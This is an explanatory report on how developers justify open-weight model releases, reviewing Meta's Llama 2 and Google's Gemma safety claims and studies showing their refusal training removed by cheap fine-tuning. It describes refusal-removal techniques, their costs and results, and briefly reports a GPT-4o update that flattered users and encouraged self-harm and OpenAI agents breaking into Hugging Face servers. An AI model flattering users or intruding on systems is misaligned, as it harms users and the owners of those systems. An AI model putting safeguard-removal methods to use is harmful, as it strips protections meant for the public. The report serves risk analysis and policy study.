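# Risk assessments for open-weight model releases after safety tuning proved removable

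## What a release risk assessment has to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight language models. Developers can't withdraw weights once they are published, so some explain in writing why they judge the risk acceptable. This explanation, whether a separate document or part of a longer technical report, is a release risk assessment. The early assessments, especially Meta's for Llama 2 in 2023, relied on safety tuning, which is further training, after the main training run, that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Experiments from 2023 on showed that anyone who has the weights can remove this tuning cheaply. Whether an assessment can still rely on safety tuning depends on exactly what a developer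 hands over with the weights.

### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its weights are the numbers that determine these predictions, and training means adjusting them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The model learns most of what it will know about chemistry or programming at this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The resulting base model does little except continue text, so it may well follow a question with a list of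 further questions. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests, using examples paired with suitable answers. Safety tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards the model for refusing. Developers often do both through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. These later stages produce the chat model.

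Safety tuning comes late in training and changes whether the model answers a request, but it leaves most of the knowledge from pretraining in place. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, still credit RLHF with making chatbots fit for the public. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was already good enough for many of the things people later did with ChatGPT, but was liable to answer an innocent prompt with offensive stereotypes. Developers measure the effect of safety tuning by giving the model a set of harmful test requests and reporting its refusal rate, the share it declines.

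Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights, usually the code to run them, and often the base model as well as the chat model. The developer generally keeps the training data and training code. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has little power to enforce it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

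### What a developer gives up

A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls. Users reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The developer can filter what goes in and out, watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. When Anthropic found people using Claude, its hosted model, in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

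Developers cannot enforce any of these controls once the weights are released. They can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave it out, and developers cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. They also cannot recall the model, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies elsewhere remain. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after release to be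 capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that the model eventually came down but still circulates widely.

A developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot recall published weights, so an assessment of a weight release must meet a higher standard. A mistaken judgement about a hosted model does harm only until someone notices and corrects it. A judgement about published weights has to hold for as long as copies survive, even against modification methods nobody had thought of at release. DeepSeek accepts part of this in a December 2026 policy under which approval to offer a model on its own servers no longer includes approval to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

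### The benefits on the other side of the scale

Every assessment has to weigh the benefits that lead developers to give up these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, sorts the benefits into transparency and oversight, research, adoption and innovation, and a wider diffusion of power. Outsiders can check a developer's claims. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Open weights can also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used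 open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack.

It is harder to say how large these benefits are, though even those who worry most about release agree that there are some. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft shepherded, argues from the history of open-source software. It had 235 corporate signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined late and Anthropic stayed out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Özcan and colleagues looked for economic evidence but also had to rely on studies of open-source software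 and open science, because few studies measured open-weight models directly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), adds that some of the benefits require more than weights. For instance, tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data.

### The argument from safety tuning

Written out, the early case for release has two premises and a conclusion:

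1. The tested model refuses harmful requests.
2. The model people use is the model tested.
3. So harmful use of the model is limited.

Assessments offer refusal rates as evidence for the first premise and usually leave the second unstated. For a hosted model, this omission is excusable because the developer decides which version runs. Even so, users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, and these show that the first premise was too strong. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further, and researchers have used that service to weaken its refusals. But in both cases the developer can respond by adding a filter or closing the service.

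Once the weights are published, there is no longer reason to accept the second premise, because whoever holds them decides which version runs and can make a new one in several ways. They can use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove safeguards or raise harmful ability. They can also edit the weights directly, or interfere with the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Researchers have found a direction in these activations, called the refusal direction, that largely governs whether the model refuses. Refusal removal is the general name for any such change that stops a model from refusing while keeping its abilities.

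Raising a chat model's refusal rate from 90 to 100 per cent does not show that its release is safer against an attacker who removes the safety tuning, because the developer measured that rate on the released weights and the attacker will use modified ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, says that refusal tests in recent open-weight releases have "one key flaw", which is that they study the released version.

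Misuse is not limited to the few people who know how to modify a model. Narayanan and colleagues observe that ordinary users want finished products and will not install an open model to tinker with it, but these users can download a model that someone else has already modified. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from users who change nothing, through skilled developers and professional teams, to organisations with the resources of a model developer. They stress that models pass between these groups, so a capable team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models after refusal removal. Fewer people could misuse the very largest models, because few individuals own the hardware to run them. Tse and colleagues accordingly see the misuse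 risk at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced actors, who are also the least likely to find refusal removal difficult.

Safety tuning still protects users of the unmodified chat model from unintended harm, and it deters casual wrongdoers. Narayanan and colleagues defend it on these grounds while calling it pointless against adversaries who can write code or have a small budget. A refusal rate is good evidence of how the downloaded model behaves before anyone changes it. That evidence may stop applying even for well-meaning users, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals.

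### Two arguments that can take its place

If the second premise is gone, an assessment needs an argument that remains sound when people change the model. Two are available.

The first argument is that even a modified version could not do enough harm. It rests on a worst-case estimate of the harmful ability that a capable attacker could obtain from the released weights, assuming the attacker has removed the model's refusals. The developer must first specify the attacker. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, a strong training infrastructure and computing time worth millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The developer then has to do what this attacker would do to bring out the most the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it may involve prompting, tools such as a web browser, or more training on dangerous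 subject matter. OpenAI calls its version of this further training malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Ordinary tests of the released model are not enough, because they show only the minimum that a modified version could do.

A risk assessment also has to compare measured abilities with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help, which they would otherwise lack, in creating known biological threats. This threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Most tests measure the model alone, so the assessment must also justify inferring uplift from test scores. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open weights than for a hosted model with the same released abilities, since fewer safeguards stand between ability and harm. They would also make it depend on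 how well the receiving society can absorb an attack, for instance on whether companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

The other argument concedes that the model may be dangerous and holds that its release changes little. Its subject is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. By January 2025 a broad consensus had formed that this was the right way to judge openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The fullest early account of what it takes comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who ask an analyst to

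- name the threat and the people behind it,
- describe the risk that exists without open models,
- describe the existing defences,
- give evidence of what open models add,
- consider how easily new defences could meet the addition, and
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They held seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

The authors reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, because open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, many ran on a laptop or a phone, and plausible defences were hard to find. The judgment on vulnerabilities dates from early 2024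 and assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. A developer would need to test that assumption again before applying the judgment to a 2026 model.

To support a marginal-risk claim, the developer therefore has to measure the candidate model and a baseline in the same way. The baseline could be web search, a closed model with its safeguards, or the best open-weight model already in circulation. The choice can decide the result, because a model that trails the best closed systems may still be well ahead of anything an attacker can already download and modify.

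The two arguments can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model may be too dangerous on a worst-case estimate yet add little risk because an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. It is also possible for a model to be far more capable than all earlier open models and still not capable enough to cause serious harm. Both arguments have limits. For example, small additions to risk can accumulate over many releases. Both also require finding out what the model can do after an attacker has modified it, which refusal tests do not show.

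A developer that can make neither argument may keep the model hosted, release it in stages, or change the model itself. Highly tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive deliberate changes to the weights, would restore something like the second premise, since the version people use would keep refusing unless they put great effort into altering it. Casper and colleagues think such methods can at most make removal difficult, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. Data filtering instead addresses the worst case. The developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it, and an attacker who removes the refusals must also supply the missing knowledge.

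## Llama 2 and Gemma: releases argued from safety tuning

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. The next month someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

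Meta openly released LLaMA's successor in July 2023 for research and commercial use. The release consisted of a base model, Llama 2, and a chat model, Llama 2-Chat, each in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta gave its reasons for judging the release acceptable in several documents. The fullest is the technical paper by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), *Llama 2*, whose appendix contains a model card summarizing the model's design, intended uses and limits. The other main document is Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), written for developers who build products on the model.

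Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review from the time of the release, estimated that safety evaluations make up almost half of the paper and judged the results imperfect but a step in the right direction. Meta also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back because there had not been enough time for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output.

### How Meta trained the chat model to refuse

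Meta began Llama 2's safety tuning with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts that might draw an unsafe answer from the model, then wrote the answer it should give. Their instructions listed the risk categories to cover: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity such as encouraging self-harm, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. They also listed ways of asking, including false premises, misspellings, role play and languages other than English. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and gave further information where possible. Meta collected 27,540 supervised examples, most for general helpfulness. It stopped after a few thousand safety examples because the model's safe answers were by then often more detailed than the average annotator's.

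Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators again wrote provocative prompts, but this time they chose the safer of two answers from the model. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety together. In 35 per cent of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, in 47 per cent both were safe, and in the remaining 18 per cent only the preferred answer was safe.

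Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. A reward model starts as a copy of the chat model but outputs a score for an answer instead of text. Training adjusts it to reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where r is the score, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that Meta set higher when the annotators saw a larger difference between the answers. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. On test pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, the finished safety reward model agreed with them 94.3 per cent of the time. Over all the safety test pairs, many of them close calls, agreement was 64.5 per cent.

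Meta then trained five successive versions of the chat model. For most of them, the largest model produced several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the answer with the highest reward. In the last stage Meta added proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model continually as it earns rewards. The reward in this stage used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score if the prompt had a safety tag or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. At that threshold the reward model flagged 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, and 89 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

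Touvron and colleagues also measured the effect of the safety data by training six variants of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety samples. As the share of safety samples grew, the average safety score rose markedly and the worst answers disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, the model also refused more legitimate requests. These false refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

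In the third technique, context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. Applying this to all prompts made some good answers vague and increased false refusals, so Meta used it only on hostile prompts, and only where the safety reward model scored the new answer above the old one.

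More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contractors and outside vendors with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used their successful attacks in further training. It measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, but an expert still needed only a little over two hours, on average, to find a prompt that worked. When Meta retried earlier successful prompts on a new candidate model, about 90 per cent of them failed.

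### The violation rates

In its final evaluation, Meta gave roughly 2,000 hostile prompts to its own chat models and several competitors. Three raters judged each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, had the next lowest rates, followed by the open-weight models MPT and Vicuna. Falcon's violation rate was similar to that of the withheld 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating was much lower because its answers were less helpful and typically a sentence or two long. Llama 2-Chat's weakest category was unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

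The contrast was starker in an automatic test of toxic language, where the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text in 24.6 per cent of cases and the corresponding chat model in 0.01 per cent.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the prompt set could not cover real use, that raters' judgements were partly subjective, and that Meta's content standards probably favoured Meta's own models. The results are still good evidence that the tuning worked on the chat model as released.

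### What Meta claimed, and on what grounds

Safety tuning is only one of several parts of Meta's case for release. In the paper's introduction, Touvron and colleagues say they believe that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Meta uses the safety work to support the condition "when done safely" and argues for the benefit on other grounds.

Touvron and colleagues make mostly modest claims for safety tuning. They write that they had "made strides" in limiting toxic and otherwise problematic responses and that more work remained. They claim more when discussing people who might seek information about bioterrorism or cybercrime, writing that they had tuned the models to avoid such topics and to "diminish any capabilities they might have offered for those use cases".

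The evaluation supports the first half of that claim, since avoiding a topic is a behaviour. Showing that a capability has diminished would require trying to elicit it from a model without refusals. The closest the main text comes is a statement that red teamers ran specific tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings marginal and say they were mitigated, but give no figures and do not describe the tasks. If the untuned model would have been little help to a weapons maker, that would have been a strong reason for release that did not depend on refusals, but Meta did not develop this argument.

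Meta gave other reasons for releasing the model openly. It expected outside researchers and companies to find faults and improve the models: "Collaboration will make these models better and safer." It also argued that open release would spread expertise beyond a few large companies and spare small businesses the cost of pretraining, which had taken 3.3 million hours of processor time for Llama 2. Most of these claimed benefits do not depend on whether the safety tuning lasts. The claim that openness improves safety is more open to doubt, because the access that lets a researcher repair a model also lets someone else remove its safety tuning.

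To get the weights from Meta, users had to share contact details and accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, and an accompanying policy prohibited illegal and harmful uses. Meta also set up channels for reporting violations. It did not claim that these terms would stop a determined attacker. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because approving applicants individually had not prevented the earlier LLaMA weights from leaking.

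Meta left much of the remaining responsibility to downstream developers. In the model card, it told them to test and tune Llama 2 for their own application before deploying it. In the guide, it advised them to define a content policy, fine-tune the model to fit it, filter prompts and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. Meta warned that safeguards built through tuning "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted".

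That warning concerns users of a finished product who type in hostile prompts, and the remedy is for the developer to add filters, though out of context it can look like an admission that safety tuning is removable. In nearly all of the guide, the developer holding the weights is responsible and the adversary is a customer. A malicious developer can ignore the guide and leave out the filters, so the licence is the only part of Meta's case that addresses such a developer.

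### No test of a modified model

The main text of the paper describes no attempt to train the refusals out of the finished chat model. Meta evaluated successive versions of its own model and tested the base model on standard measures of truthfulness, toxicity and bias. The closest Meta came was the experiment with six variants, one of which had received no safety data. But Meta made that variant to see how much safety data was worth adding. It scored the answers with its reward models and did not investigate what a hostile user could do with the variant.

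The variants in the experiment were about equally helpful regardless of how much safety data they were trained on, so refusing harmful requests was largely separable from being useful. This does not prove that someone could remove refusals from a finished model without damaging it, because training a model on less safety data is different from undoing its safety training. But the result did make that possibility worth testing before release.

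Users were also likely to remove the safety tuning, even by accident. In the guide, Meta encouraged developers to train the chat model further on data from their own field, and said that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". Meta evidently had responsible fine-tuning in mind, which can add safeguards if the data is suitable. But the guide does not mention that fine-tuning might also remove them, as researchers demonstrated on Llama 2 later that year. Meta could not have known about those experiments when it made its decision, but it supported its case with tests of the unmodified model even though it planned for others to modify it.

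### The base model and the unfiltered data

Two weak points were already visible in July 2023. The first was the base model. Someone who wanted a chat model that did not refuse could download Llama 2 and train it to follow instructions using examples without refusals, rather than attack Llama 2-Chat. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had found that tens of thousands of good supervised examples were enough for a high-quality result, which suggested that this training would take fairly little data.

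Vicuna, a chat model that outside researchers had built from the first LLaMA, had one of the higher violation rates in Meta's evaluation. The researchers were not trying to produce a harmful model, but they had already shown that a small group could turn Meta's base weights into a usable chatbot without reproducing Meta's safety work.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the base model was different, telling its users to be "particularly cautious" and to deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning. This is sound advice for a company building a product, but an attacker would ignore it, and Llama 2-Chat's violation rates do not measure how the base model behaves. There were good reasons to publish a base model. Researchers need one to study what each stage of training does, and developers can adapt it more freely. An assessment could have weighed those benefits against the lack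 of safety tuning, but Meta's did not treat the two models as separate release decisions.

*Llama we doing this again*, a commentary on the release, also conjectures that overly strict safety measures in an open model might even reduce overall safety, because frequent false refusals affect which models harmless users choose to run. If so, Meta's choice of how cautious to make Llama 2-Chat also influenced how many people looked for a version without that caution.

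The second weak point was the pretraining data. Meta removed some sites that held a lot of personal information about private individuals, but otherwise chose not to filter out harmful material. Touvron and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that a model that has seen hate speech is more useful for detecting it, that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text by or about some demographic groups, and that a model trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples during tuning to become reasonably safe. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2 per cent of documents in a sample of the English data as more likely toxic than not.

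The third reason matters most for an open release. Meta left material in the base model partly because this made the later safety tuning more efficient. That can be a sensible choice for a hosted model, where users only reach the tuned version. When the weights are public, it means relying on limits to the model's behaviour instead of limits to its knowledge, and limits to behaviour are easier to remove.

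But this criticism applies only in part, because Meta was discussing toxic language and bias, and the paper's discussion of filtering does not cover instructions for weapons. Stricter filtering of slurs would have done little to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. Meta's reasoning shows that in 2023 it saw data filtering as a way to improve a model's behavior, with drawbacks, and did not consider it as protection against people who would retrain the model.

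### Google's first Gemma report

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, with 2 and 7 billion weights. Like Meta, it published base models alongside the chat models. The technical report, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), describes safety tuning similar to Meta's. Google trained the chat models on example answers, then on human preferences through a reward model. To help choose the training mixture, it had a larger model compare answers to prompts that tested safety and other qualities.

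Google filtered the pretraining data more than Meta had. It used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content and certain personal information, with the stated aim of reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The filtering again targeted what the model might say unprompted, and the report does not present it as a way to keep dangerous knowledge from an attacker.

The safety evaluation was smaller and used about 400 prompts. Human raters compared Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model of similar size. For Gemma 1.1, an update of the February models, the 7-billion-parameter version had a win rate of 63.5 per cent and the 2-billion version 60.1 per cent, with ties split evenly. These rates measure how often raters preferred Gemma's answers, not how often either model gave a harmful one, so they cannot be compared with Meta's violation rates. Google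 also reported benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, but had been unable to run them on Llama 2 "due to restrictive licensing". Meta had given outside scrutiny as a reason for openness, but its licence prevented that kind of scrutiny in this case.

The larger difference from Meta is that Google described the problem of release more directly. Mesnard and colleagues write that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", despite the prohibitions in the terms of use, and say that stronger protection needs further research. They say they emphasize safety because the release is irreversible, and they note that no established framework existed for evaluating the harms of open models. Like Meta, however, they report no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. The measures they list, from data filtering to red teaming, mainly address the other danger they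 name, that the unmodified model will behave badly towards ordinary developers and users.

So Google needed another reason to accept the risk of malicious fine-tuning. Mesnard and colleagues expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the larger systems people could already use. This is a marginal-risk argument, and it could hold even if Gemma's safety tuning were completely removed. Elsewhere in the report, they attribute their confidence in a net benefit to their "extensive safety evaluations and mitigations", which brings back the argument from safety tuning. They do not say how much weight they give each argument.

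The marginal-risk claim was plausible for models this small, but Google gave little evidence for it. The report does not name the larger systems, which may have included hosted models with their controls intact. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is a fairer baseline, since anyone could already download and modify it. It scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 64.3 for the larger Gemma. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, Gemma scored higher, with 32.3 per cent against 29.9. Meta and Google ran their tests separately, so small gaps mean little, and neither test measures help with serious harm. To show that the difference was negligible, Google would have needed to compare the models on tasks relevant to misuse.

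Google left room to revise its conclusion as models became more capable. Mesnard and colleagues wrote that the company might then test models for longer, release them in stages or find other ways of giving access.

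## Cheap fine-tuning that removed Llama's refusals

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, researchers began to publish results from a test that was missing from Meta's documents. They trained the finished chat model a little further and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. In four papers from that month, a very small amount of training removed most of the refusals. A fifth paper, from 2024, repeats the test on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models.

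### Five experiments on Meta's models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers, which took about one hour on a GPU. They asked each model 200 new questions from three categories of harm that the training had not covered. Before the training, the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers. Afterwards they gave harmful answers to 98.5 and 99.5 per cent of the questions respectively. Although all the training examples were single exchanges in English, the change carried over to longer conversations and to Chinese and French.

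Before the training, Falcon gave violating answers to 25.5 per cent of the questions, and Llama 2-Chat had the lowest rate of the eight models. Afterwards, every model did so for between 98 and 99.5 per cent. Meta's more thorough safety tuning had produced a better chat model but had not made it harder to modify.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues used even less training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They collected 330 test requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score each answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on ten harmful examples took only five updates to the weights and raised the share of answers with the worst score from 0.3 to 50 per cent. With 50 or 100 examples, the share was about 80 per cent.

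Neither group tried the largest Llama 2-Chat, which has 70 billion parameters. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned it for less than $200, including the training examples and the rent of one GPU. The unmodified model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the modified one refused 5. Under a simple jailbreak prompt, the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the time, while the modified 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions never refused. So someone who has the weights can get past refusals much more reliably than someone who can only write prompts.

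In *BadLlama* (2023), an overlapping team of Gade, Lermen and colleagues modified the 13-billion-parameter version, also for less than $200. They estimated that pretraining the same model had cost about $553,000 in computing time. Others had already published "uncensored" relatives of Llama 2. The leading one of that size on Hugging Face refused 13 per cent of a set of 520 harmful requests, while the team's version, which they did not release, refused 2 per cent.

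By the following summer the cost had fallen to almost nothing. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used standard methods to remove Llama 3's refusals in 5 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods, one of which involves no training, reduced these times further. Removing the smaller model's refusals on a free online service took half an hour. The result is a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3.

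The table gives the main results. The example counts for Lermen and Gade come from Volkov, who also worked at Palisade Research and reused their training data.

| Experiment | Model | Training examples | Cost or computing time | Harmful requests, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100 | About 1 GPU hour | Violating answers: 0% to 98.5% | Average of six tests: 47.2 to 47.3 |
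| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 | About 1 GPU hour | Violating answers: 0% to 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8 to 55.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 or 100 | Five weight updates for the 10 examples | Answers with the worst harm score: 0.3% to 50% (10 examples) or 80% (100) | Main results cover safety only |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% | MMLU (academic knowledge): 62 to 63 |
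| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | About 18,000 | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | About 5,000 or 18,000 | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | Attempts to comply, by category: 0–23% to 86–97% | MMLU: 58 to 57; school mathematics: 76 to 68 |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | About 5,000 or 18,000 | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Attempts to comply, by category: 6–40% to 91–100% | MMLU: 72 to 74; school mathematics: 92 to 87 |

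Rates in different rows are not comparable because each team used its own requests and counting method. Gade and colleagues, for instance, got the figures above by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. A model can avoid those phrases and still be useless, so they also had contractors judge answers to a second set of requests without knowing which model had written them. The modified model followed about 99.5 per cent of the instructions in most categories and about 90 per cent of those asking for hate speech.

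The models mostly kept their general abilities after fine-tuning. The clearest exception was school mathematics on Llama 3, where scores fell by about eight points for the smaller model and five for the larger. Volkov calls the overall loss minimal, but he used shortened tests, which only approximate the full scores. Yang and colleagues also found that the mathematics score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fell from 43.1 to 40.6. An attacker may therefore lose a little performance on tasks that take several steps of reasoning, but not enough to make removing refusals unattractive.

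### Why so little training is enough

Meta had used about 100,000 safety samples in its tuning experiments, so it is surprising that 100 examples could undo the result. Part of the explanation is that adding and removing refusals are the same kind of operation. In its simplest form, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

sum over all examples of −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

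Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer after reading the request. The sum falls as the example answers become more probable, so the model learns to refuse or comply depending on which the examples show. The calculation has no term for preserving the earlier training.

Removing refusals is also an easier task than training them. Meta had to teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, across many subjects and phrasings. An attacker does not need the model to make this distinction. The model already answers ordinary questions, and the attacker only has to get it to answer the ones it used to decline as well. This would explain why training on some categories of harm removed refusals in others, and it is consistent with the later discovery of the refusal direction.

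The attacker does not have to teach the model the subject matter either, since most of that knowledge survives safety tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) trained models on artificial tasks, fine-tuned them, and inspected their internals to see what had happened to the original capabilities. Fine-tuning rarely altered them. It usually added a small change, which the paper calls a "wrapper", that made a capability look as if it had gone. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the capability back. The tasks were much simpler than conversation, so the study supports this explanation for Llama 2 but does not prove it.

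*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a study of Llama 2 and Gemma, traces much of safety tuning's effect to the first few tokens of an answer. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will almost certainly continue as a refusal, while one that opens with the first step of some instructions will probably continue with the second. If safety tuning mainly changes how answers begin, an attacker mainly needs to reverse that change to remove the refusals.

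This may result from the usual training methods rather than from safety tuning itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different training schedule that suppresses unsafe text much more strongly at tokens 20 to 100 of an answer. The resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer. But those attacks don't change the weights, so resisting them does not show that a model would resist further training.

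One of Volkov's results illustrates that removing a model's refusals can make it attempt to recite a text but does not enable it to recite one it never memorised. Most categories in his test count any attempt to comply as a success, but the copyright category requires the answer to reproduce the protected text correctly. Fine-tuning raised the success rate steeply in every other category, but the copyright rate fell from 27 to 17 per cent on the smaller Llama 3 and stayed about level on the larger, at 33 and 32 per cent.

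### Harmless training also weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues also studied fine-tuning by users who mean no harm. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on three widely used collections of harmless examples, going through each collection once and following Meta's official recommendations. Two of the collections contained ordinary instructions with good answers. The share of answers with the worst harm score rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent after training on one and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent after the other. The third collection, which teaches a model to discuss images, raised the share from 0 to 18.8 per cent.

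These figures are well below those for deliberate removal, and in most cases the model still did not give the most harmful kind of answer. But a company that adapted Llama 2-Chat for its own product could have lost a good part of the safety tuning without noticing, since its tests would probably focus on the product. Less careful training settings generally did more damage. The damage seemed consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

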